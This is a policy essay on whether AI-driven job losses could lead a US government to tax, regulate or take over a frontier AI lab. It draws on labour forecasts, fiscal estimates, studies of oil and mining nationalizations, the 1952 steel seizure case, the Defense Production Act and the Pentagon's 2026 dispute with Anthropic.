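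AI-related job losses could reach older workers next. Goldman's economists find that workers aged 35 and over suffer most after AI-related layoffs, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Few people have been laid off this way so far, but older workers are the group whose job losses would put mortgages and family incomes at risk. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board judged that the overall effects on the labour market were small and somewhat mixed, and that most of the transition was probably still to come (Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

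### Forecasts of much larger losses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, repeats the forecast and covers an essay from that June in which Amodei argued that lasting, large-scale job loss might be inherent in a technology that reproduces so much of human thinking. The forecast is his judgement of where the models are heading and does not come from a published economic model. He knows the models unusually well, but unemployment also depends on how quickly employers reorganize and what other work appears.

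Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect from AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). The headline overstates the conflict, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei, the CEO, was describing the next few years. Anthropic's published scenarios cover both views and extend to the loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*).

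A report from Senator Sanders's office in October 2025 gave a far larger number, nearly 100 million American jobs, or more than half the country's total. His staff had asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of the work in different occupations AI and automation could replace over ten years. ChatGPT's estimate of what might be technically possible leaves out cost, regulation, customers' preferences and new jobs, so it deserves little weight as a forecast. It still shows what sort of number a senator can present to the public.

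Goldman uses a more explicit method, which assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent and estimates from earlier technologies how many workers such a gain would displace. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that up to 9 percent of workers would be displaced and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3 percent. In August 2025, the bank had used the same productivity assumption to estimate that 6 to 7 percent would be displaced, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. The forecast depends on that assumption being right and on AI affecting employment much as earlier technologies did.

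Briggs's more useful finding is that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk or machine operator, held steady while the economy grew but fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. It never recovered. Across 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Companies seem to put off replacing people until a downturn forces them to cut costs.

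If that pattern holds, stable employment figures during an expansion are weak evidence that the danger has passed. A recession with some other cause, perhaps a collapse in AI investment, could bring several years of postponed job losses at once. Responsibility for those losses would also be hard to establish, because labs could blame the recession and their critics could cite the jobs that never came back.

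### What lower pay would do to the federal budget

The US government depends heavily on taxes on work. It collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office, including about $2.7 trillion from the individual income tax and $1.75 trillion from payroll taxes, which mainly fund Social Security and Medicare. Payroll taxes fall almost entirely on earnings, and wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income that Americans report on their tax returns. If wages also account for two-thirds of income tax revenue, taxes on work supply about two-thirds of all federal revenue.

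Americans earn about $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so a 10 percent fall would remove $1.3 trillion. If tax receipts from wages fell in proportion, the federal government would lose about $175 billion in payroll tax and a similar amount in income tax. The total, about $350 billion, is nearly 7 percent of federal revenue. The tax loss would be smaller if the lost wages were mainly those of entry-level workers, who pay little income tax.

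Spending would rise as well. At average pay, a 10 percent fall in the wage bill corresponds to about 16 million lost jobs. If half of those workers drew unemployment insurance of $450 a week for 26 weeks, the usual maximum in most states, the benefits would cost about $94 billion. The first-year gap would then be about $445 billion, enough to increase the 2025 deficit by a quarter, before any extra spending on health care or food assistance.

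| Effect of a 10 percent fall in wages | First-year amount |
|---|---|
| Lost payroll tax | $175 billion |
| Lost income tax | About $175 billion |
| Added unemployment insurance | About $94 billion |
| Total | About $445 billion |

The government could borrow that much, which is about 1.5 percent of GDP and a fraction of what Congress spent during the pandemic. The second year would be harder, because unemployment insurance would have run out and revenue would not have recovered. Replacing even half of the lost pay would cost $650 billion a year for as long as the jobs stayed lost.

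Taxes on higher profits would replace some of the lost revenue. If all $1.3 trillion became taxable corporate profit, the 21 percent corporate tax would bring in about $273 billion. Actual receipts would probably be much lower because companies can deduct equipment spending, customers may receive part of the gain as lower prices, and a lab that loses money owes no tax on profits.

This is the fiscal case for looking beyond existing taxes, though it is not by itself a case for taking over a lab. The payments now under discussion are also small compared with a lost salary. Sanders's proposed public stake in AI companies would pay Americans $1,000 a year (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), while the average lost job in this calculation paid about $80,000.

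### How job loss changes votes

The best evidence that job loss moves voters comes from trade with China. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues compared American areas by how much Chinese competition their industries faced. Imports can also rise because of changes inside the United States, such as a shift in what Americans buy, so the economists used Chinese sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's growing capacity to export. More exposed areas became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and shifted towards Republican presidential candidates. In areas where most residents belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, exposure instead favoured liberal Democrats.

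In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists estimated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton and she would have won. Trump carried each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a modest effect could have decided the election without most displaced workers changing sides. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen estimated that the same three states would also have gone to Clinton if exposure to industrial robots had not increased in the preceding years.

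Neither result is evidence that voters would want the government to run the companies responsible. The vote in exposed areas moved towards a candidate who promised tariffs and lower business taxes. Job loss made voters more open to change, but politicians chose which changes to offer.

White-collar job losses may also provoke a weaker political response than factory closures. A factory closure hits a whole town on a known date, but Garekar describes AI job losses as diffuse. When an employer stops recruiting graduates, thousands of people have worse prospects but no shared workplace to organize around. Many of them live in large cities that already vote heavily for one party, where a shift of a few percentage points is unlikely to change the result. Young people are also less likely to vote than older people.

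On the other hand, educated professionals vote and donate more than factory workers, and they have better access to journalists and politicians. They would also blame American companies with well-known chief executives rather than a foreign country. The trade studies can't show which of these differences would matter more. A rise in layoffs among mid-career lawyers and accountants would be a stronger test than any data so far.

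### Data centres, jobs and the 2026 midterms

Fear of AI has spread faster than job losses from AI. In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 19 percent expected it to improve the economy. Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Such broad support for regulation could help a future government justify binding orders to labs, but it doesn't amount to support for public ownership.

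The most visible anger about AI is over data centres. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building them in their area, nearly half of them strongly, and voters in the November midterms passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Residents complain about noise, water use and electricity bills, which have risen by as much as 267 percent over five years in some areas. People with these complaints may not be worried about losing work. Building data centres also creates work, and Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to them are 319,000 above the normal trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

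Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same elections, but the result is not good evidence of how voters felt about AI and jobs. Unemployment was low, but prices had risen by about 3.7 percent over the year and hourly wages by only 3 percent, so many workers could buy less than before. Voters also tend to vote against the president's party in midterms.

The new majority could still change what happens if job losses grow. Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee that covers labour, which would let him hold hearings, and he plans to reintroduce his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Brookings Institution's Darrell West told Xinhua that he expected Democrats to propose job incentives and more education and training. Those are ordinary remedies, and with unemployment at 4 percent the party has little reason to go further. The data-centre votes could affect labs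 sooner, because a county that refuses a building permit limits their computing power even if unemployment stays low.

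## Why a government might take over a lab instead of taxing or regulating it

If unemployment passed 10 percent, voters would probably demand more than training and job incentives, but a new tax or a larger benefit would still be far simpler than buying or commandeering OpenAI. Anyone who expects a takeover on economic grounds has to defend five claims:

1. AI displaces so many workers that it causes a crisis.
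2. Voters blame the labs.
3. Taxes, payments to workers, regulation and a pause in development all look inadequate.
4. The government can run a lab, or direct it well enough to get what it wants.
5. The government gains more from a takeover than the takeover costs.

### Objections and replies

The employment figures so far are evidence against a crisis, but a recession could quickly change them if Goldman Sachs is right about postponed job cuts.

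People who lose their jobs also rarely blame AI. In Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025), a survey of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the past year, 73 percent said AI had nothing to do with it and 13 percent thought it had played a part. The sample is small and predates the layoffs of 2026. But voters can also blame the labs for job losses they have only heard about or expect. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 percent of people aged 18 to 34 believed that AI had cost them or someone they knew a job. This doesn't measure displacement, because many people can know the same person who was laid off. In Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), only 11 percent of adults rejected the prediction that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years.

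Blame may not turn into organized pressure, although office workers can still vote. Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that these workers can't easily unionize against AI because their jobs disappear before they come to see themselves as a group.

The claim that ordinary remedies look inadequate is the weakest of the five. In a Milken Institute-Harris Poll published by Fortune (2026), 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to start preparing workers for the change. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults chose from seven responses. About 40 percent wanted a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for everyone, 37 percent wanted free retraining, and 36 percent wanted easier access to unemployment benefits. Only 18 percent wanted to ban AI.

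That list did not include public ownership. When Verasight asked about it later the same month, 69 percent of 1,690 adults supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support reached 81 percent among people under 30, and 48 percent of Republicans supported the idea even when the question linked it to Bernie Sanders (Verasight, 2026). Many Americans seem willing to support any plan that would make AI companies pay them. Neither survey asked whether officials should run the labs.

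Natali thinks payments and retraining would help only temporarily, because money can replace lost wages but not the identity that came with the work. He wants displaced workers to own the capital that replaced them. But workers could own shares without any government control, so his argument only partly supports a takeover. A stronger argument for a takeover is that taxes on labs may not capture the gains from AI. A lab that makes losses owes no tax on profits, and most of the gains may go to the companies that use AI. But a government that owned the lab wouldn't receive its customers' profits either. Under a pause, employers could still replace people with the models they already have.

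Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, and running a lab is harder. But officials could keep the lab's managers and researchers and change only their instructions, which would work if those people stayed.

Polls can't show whether a government would gain more than it would lose by taking over a lab. Economists have studied this trade-off mainly in oil and mining, where governments have repeatedly had to choose between taxing a company and seizing it.

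### What governments did with oil and copper

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between a foreign company and the country where it invests. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the company has the stronger position at first because it has skills the country lacks and can invest elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has paid for a mine, it can't take the mine away, and local firms gradually learn the business. If profits turn out larger than expected, the old terms look like a bad deal, and the government demands higher taxes or takes the mine.

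Companies can make a takeover more expensive. Before Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances at home and abroad, and it obtained nearly full compensation. Anaconda, also American, had no such allies in Chile and received nothing. The labs' debts to Google, Amazon and Microsoft might protect them similarly, since those companies would have reason to fight a seizure that threatened their contracts.

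Vernon's theory works less well outside mining. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no built-in tendency for their bargains to become obsolete. A company that keeps supplying new technology keeps the government dependent on it. In this respect a frontier lab is closer to a manufacturer than to a mine. Its data centres can't move, but a confiscated model falls behind within about three months, by jhallard's estimate.

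The theory also doesn't easily explain when nationalizations happened. Andersson points out that nationalizations of foreign subsidiaries almost stopped after the mid-1970s, although governments' ability to run the subsidiaries should have kept growing.

Oil prices explain the timing better. In a VoxEU article, the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin described 73 nationalizations of foreign oil companies between 1960 and 2002. Most came in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. Nationalizations almost stopped when prices fell, and resumed when prices recovered in the 2000s.

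Private oil companies usually produce more efficiently than state-owned ones, so when prices are high, a government should do better by taxing a company more heavily than by seizing it. The three economists argue that governments sometimes seize companies anyway because no outside court can hold them to a deal to collect taxes and leave the company in place. The deal lasts only while both sides gain from keeping it. Each year the government compares the money it could seize now with the taxes it could collect later from a well-run company. When the price is high enough, seizing the company is worth more, even though it reduces output. Strong checks on the executive make seizure less likely because they make a promise not to seize more credible.

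In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) used data for 1960 to 2006 and found that nationalization was more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak, as their model predicts. This held when they compared each country with itself at different times, so the result doesn't merely reflect a few countries that seize companies often.

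*Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) disputes part of the explanation. The 2011 model assumes that a company can keep all its revenue and refuse to pay tax, which limits how much the government can charge, but oil companies rarely do this. The 2013 paper suggests instead that contracts insure the government against low oil prices. The company pays the government something even when oil is cheap, and in return keeps large profits when oil is expensive, which is when the government is most tempted to break the contract. The paper also finds that seizures were more likely when prices were high, when the country had long experience of producing oil, and when the government faced few consequences for breaking a contract. The US government has no comparable experience of training frontier models.

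*Price or politics?* (Duncan 2006) is probably the most relevant study for an economic crisis. Duncan found 50 cases between 1960 and 2002, 37 of them in the 1970s, in which developing countries took a larger share of foreign mining projects than their contracts allowed. He tested whether governments acted from opportunism, when prices were high, or from desperation, when prices were low, and found that they acted during booms. Slow growth, balance-of-payments trouble and political upheaval made no clear difference, except that seizures were more common soon after independence.

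Governments short of money were no more likely to seize a mine than those doing well, which is some evidence against the prediction that a crisis will lead to a takeover. But AI could produce record profits and mass unemployment together, and these data provide little evidence about that combination. *Privatization and Nationalization Cycles* (Chang, Hevia and Loayza, 2010) reviews evidence that nationalization is more likely when inequality worsens and a minority seems to receive the gains. It also notes that nationalizations became common in Latin America in the 1930s, partly in reaction to the Great Depression.

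Governments that wanted more from a mining boom often just raised a company's taxes. Duncan's cases included 18 tax increases aimed at particular mining companies, 20 seizures of assets and 12 forced increases in the government's shareholding.

The studies reached different findings on democracy. Duncan found that democracies were more likely to take a larger share, while Guriev and colleagues found nationalization more common where democracy was weak. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) suggests a way to reconcile these findings by separating competition for office from limits on what officeholders may do. In his model, more competition can raise the risk of expropriation where competition is low or moderate. American politicians compete hard for votes, but Congress and the courts can still stop a president from seizing a company. A crisis would therefore raise the risk of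 a takeover more if it weakened those checks than if it only made voters angry.

Labs also differ from the companies in these studies. *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) finds that governments seize natural-resource companies more often than others. Most frontier labs are American companies with American shareholders, voters and lobbyists. Even in the largest wave of expropriation, governments in developing countries took less than 5 percent of foreign-owned firms (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2023).

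### A rule for the decision

The choice between taking over a lab and leaving it private can be written as a simple rule. A government that cares only about the total result should take over if:

V − C − L > T

V is what the lab would be worth to the government if the government controlled it and it kept working as well as before. C is the compensation the government pays the owners. L is the loss caused by departures and disruption, and T is what the government could get by taxing and regulating the lab instead. All four have to cover the same period, and V and T include benefits other than money.

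Suppose a lab is expected to earn $1,000 billion before tax, in today's money, after paying for its computing power. The 21 percent corporate tax would give the government $210 billion and leave the shareholders $790 billion, so the shares should sell for about $790 billion. Officials think control would also let them slow layoffs and put the models to public use, benefits they value at $150 billion. Regulation could achieve $50 billion of those benefits. Suppose also that resignations and disruption after a takeover would destroy $300 billion.

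V is $1,150 billion, C is $790 billion, L is $300 billion and T is $260 billion. A takeover yields $60 billion, which is $200 billion less than the government gets by taxing and regulating. The table shows what happens when one circumstance changes.

| Case | V | C | L | V − C − L | T | Take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,150 | 790 | 300 | 60 | 260 | No |
| Most researchers stay | 1,150 | 790 | 80 | 280 | 260 | Yes |
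| The lab avoids all profit tax | 1,150 | 1,000 | 300 | −150 | 50 | No |
| A panic halves the share price | 1,150 | 395 | 300 | 455 | 260 | Yes |

The answer reverses once L falls below $100 billion. Tax avoidance doesn't reverse it, which is surprising because the failure of taxes is one of the main arguments for a takeover. If the lab avoids tax, its owners keep the money, so the government has to pay more for the shares.

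A government that pays the full market price generally gets profits worth about what it paid. The remaining gain is the extra value of control, $100 billion in this example, which has to be weighed against the losses. Just compensation, which the US Constitution requires, therefore removes most of the financial reason for a takeover. Governments that seized oil companies often paid much less than the market price. Bolivia paid $78 million for Gulf Oil's operations there, a fraction of their value, according to Chang and colleagues.

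A panic makes the shares cheap, but the low price helps the government only if investors are too pessimistic. Officials who buy during a crash are therefore betting that they understand the lab's prospects better than the market does. If the lab's expected profits have really halved, V falls by $500 billion and a takeover loses money again.

Politicians may also apply the rule differently. A president facing an election might count this year's dividends in full and ignore losses that appear five years later, much as governments in oil-producing countries took immediate gains at the expense of future revenue. Binding orders would avoid most of C, but the owners would keep the profits and researchers could still leave.

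### How much a takeover could destroy

Much of a lab's value is in knowledge that a government can't confiscate. jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes that labs have no fixed recipe for a better model. Researchers choose many settings by intuition and sometimes can't explain why an experiment worked. This knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down, so a government couldn't get it by ordering the lab to hand over its files. It is also hard to buy. Meta recruited leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 it had not caught up with the top American labs.

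Researchers can leave easily because California has no non-compete agreements to stop them from joining a rival. Many of the most important are already so rich that higher pay might not keep them. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to help with automated killing and surveillance. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Three or four crucial people then resign within a month, probably starting with senior researchers who work on keeping models in line with human intentions.

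Nobody knows how many employees would resign if the government took over their lab. Some might stay if they believed public control served the lab's mission better than private ownership. The loss to the country would also depend on where the others went. American rivals could hire them if the government took over only one lab, but if it took over every lab, they would have to go abroad, change careers or work for the government.

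Fear of a takeover could do damage before the government acquired anything. Investors would pay less for a lab's shares, and the lab would struggle to raise the money it had promised to cloud companies. In jhallard's scenario, the government guarantees those payments to prevent wider economic damage and demands board seats in return. By then, the government's own pressure has created the financial emergency that justifies further control. The oil industry offers some evidence that the threat alone does harm. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) reports that where property rights were weak, oil companies delayed investment, production and tax payments by about two years. By comparison, jhallard estimated that American labs led their Chinese competitors by about seven months in early 2026.

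A government that runs an oil field badly can still sell the oil, but if it lets a lab's AI models become outdated, customers can switch to foreign models or to open ones that anyone may download. That would defeat a takeover meant to protect jobs, because employers could keep replacing workers with models the government didn't control. Restricting how employers use any AI system would address this more directly and wouldn't require owning a lab.

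However, L may shrink as AI improves. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard expects this to shift power from researchers to a small group of executives, whom a government can replace or pressure more easily. A lab run by 15 executives with automated research would be much less fragile than one that relied on 200 irreplaceable researchers. AI that could replace millions of professionals could probably replace many researchers too, so a takeover might become less damaging at the same time as mass unemployment made it more popular. But if the last fifty or so researchers had skills that no model could reproduce, losing them could still ruin the lab.

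### Ackerman, Thierer and Sacks

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction while people's jobs, freedom and lives are at stake. He attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He writes that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

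Ackerman goes too far in describing the bill as permission for a model to kill up to 50 people, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. His point about secrecy is stronger. Compulsory inspections could address some of that secrecy without nationalization, but they may not satisfy people who distrust both the companies and their regulators. The dangers he describes would be reasons for a takeover even at full employment.

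Adam Thierer rejects both outright ownership and what he calls soft nationalization, which includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that companies discover which ideas work by competing. Once the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and they have no good way to know. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His objection is stronger against a controlling stake than against non-voting shares. His alternative needs more detail for a crisis in which falling wages cut deeply into federal revenue.

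David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is more worried about political power. He warned that a government AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). These harms would fall on citizens, so a government that counted only its own gains and losses could easily leave them out of V and L. Yet Sacks blamed AI executives for frightening people with forecasts of mass job loss, and said he could "almost support" the Sanders plan to punish them for their stupidity. Even an opponent of nationalization accepts that fear of job loss has made public ownership more popular.

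### Whether job loss would be the cause

Job loss could also make a takeover easier when the government wants one for other reasons. Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to change its terms of service, in a dispute unrelated to unemployment. Anthropic would have had fewer defenders if millions of people had recently lost work to AI.

Resistance to government control may already be weakening. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 percent of voters considered big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future, and 47 percent chose big government. In 2019, 58 percent had chosen government and 35 percent technology companies. This distrust makes it less politically risky for a president to attempt a takeover, though it doesn't imply that voters want officials to run the companies.

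For now, this indirect role looks more likely than a takeover caused by job loss alone. Relief for displaced workers would cost less than a takeover, while a security emergency can make control of a model valuable in itself. Politicians may also try to calm public anger before it leads to a takeover. According to Ma, Trump told reporters that if Americans shared in the success of AI, "they're going to like it better". If dividends worked as he hoped, they would reduce the pressure for a takeover.

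The rights a government took would be the best clue to its motive. If it took a lab's profits and limited how employers could use its models, its main reason would probably be job loss. If it took the weights, imposed security clearances and left the profits with shareholders, it would probably be acting for security reasons, even if it announced the takeover during a wave of layoffs.

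## What US law allows and what a takeover would cost

A president would need legal authority to take over a lab, whatever the motive. The leading case on seizing companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court made President Truman give up the country's steel mills in 1952. Even if Congress authorized a takeover, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners.

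### The steel seizure of 1952

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies couldn't agree on a new contract. A federal board recommended a raise, but the companies refused to pay it unless the government let them raise their prices. The union called a strike for 9 April 1952. Hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' executives went on managing the mills under Sawyer's instructions. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next day, but Congress took no action.

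On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that such an order needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and Truman had neither. His command of the armed forces didn't let him seize private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act, did allow seizures, but the government admitted it hadn't met their conditions and called the act's procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. Congress had also rejected a power to seize companies in labour disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947.

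Later courts have relied heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

- Congress has authorized the action, openly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
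- The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and only powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone can justify the action.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already laid down other procedures for taking property.

### Seizing a lab because of unemployment

Suppose unemployment passes 10 percent and the president orders the commerce secretary to take possession of OpenAI and stop it from selling software that replaces office workers. No statute authorizes the government to seize a company for putting people out of work, so the order would fall outside Jackson's first category. The president would also have a weaker justification than Truman, who could argue that soldiers in Korea needed steel.

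The president's lawyers would probably argue for the second category, since Congress has never decided who should control an AI lab. Their opponents would have good evidence for the third, and a court would probably strike down the seizure. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress also made full employment a national goal in the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, but directed the government to rely mainly on private enterprise to reach it.

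A court might not stop a takeover quickly enough. Truman held the steel mills for eight weeks, because an appeals court let him keep them after a district judge had ruled against him. The mills were still in working order when the companies got them back. In eight weeks a government could copy a lab's weights and study its methods, and senior researchers could leave. Returning the lab to its owners would not undo any of this, so the lab would need a court order within days.

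### What the Defense Production Act still allows

The Defense Production Act no longer includes a general power of seizure, but it lets the president direct private companies. Title I covers compulsory orders, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and rules for voluntary agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

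A priority order requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. If Anthropic had too little computing power for all its customers, it would have to serve the Pentagon before a bank. Allocation is a broader power to decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Commerce Department rules allow allocation orders that make a company reduce production or use its facilities for another purpose. In principle, officials could use such an order to limit a lab's sales to employers.

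Any such order would have to promote national defense. The act defines this to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. It does not mention employment. A president's best argument would start from the definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would weaken national security, including "national economic security". Mass unemployment threatens economic security, but the definition is about damage to important systems, and these job losses would come from AI models working as intended.

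Title I also requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. The scarcity requirement fits a jobs crisis badly, because people would be complaining that AI labour was too plentiful.

A financial collapse would fit the act better. If a bankrupt lab were about to shut down a model that the National Security Agency used, the president could plausibly order the lab to keep serving the agency. The government would still have to provide money for the lab's electricity and cloud suppliers.

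Presidents have stretched the Defense Production Act before. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects to the act's "ever-expanding definition of national defense". In October 2026, President Trump formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). The administration said the resulting funding would help lower fuel prices (CBS News 2026, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). But the act's definition of national defense includes energy production, and refiners have little reason to sue over a subsidy, whereas a lab would sue over an order to stop selling its main product.

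Voluntary agreements might be more useful in a jobs crisis. Competing labs that agreed among themselves to delay products could violate antitrust law. The act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they carry out an agreement that the government sponsored and the attorney general approved. But the agreement would need a national-defense purpose, and any lab could refuse to join.

### Whether Congress has renewed the act

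Most of the act's powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap funding law that the president signed in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Some provisions are permanent, including those on voluntary agreements and a ban on using the act to control wages or prices without Congress's approval.

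A short lapse in the Defense Production Act wouldn't leave the government powerless. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts with a priority rating, but they can arguably place new priority orders under contracts that already have one, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The act lapsed for most of a year from October 1990, and again in October and November 2025.

In April, a House committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to none. The bill would extend the act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. Under the bill, the president could give priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This condition might restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

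### Emergency and procurement laws

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring a national emergency lets the president use powers that Congress has written into other laws, each with its own limits. It doesn't create a general power to seize companies. The table shows how some of the most relevant laws would apply to a lab.

| Law | What it allows | Obstacle in a jobs crisis |
|---|---|---|
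| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | Taking over a plant whose owner refuses a military order | The goods must be for military or atomic-energy use |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Export-control law | Requiring a licence for foreign access to a model | It doesn't regulate sales to American employers |
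| Supply-chain security laws | Excluding a company's products from government systems | Private employers can go on using them |

Section 18 is the law still in force that comes closest to granting the power Truman lacked. A president looking for a pretext could place a military order that a lab was sure to refuse, then seize the lab for refusing. But Congress wrote the section for plants that make "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether those words cover access to a model. After a seizure, the government would also have to run the lab to fill the military order, so section 18 would be a poor legal basis for stopping layoffs.

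### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to use such laws to change how a lab's model could be used. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon originally accepted these terms.

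Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept. Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

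The Pentagon then used procurement law. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also covered defense contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one of the designations was unlawful. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

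On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The two judges also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

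Lin's finding suggests that officials used a security power to punish a critic, but the appeals court accepted that they had a genuine security reason. If Lin is right, the designation is much closer to political capture than it would be if the Pentagon had simply disliked the contract terms.

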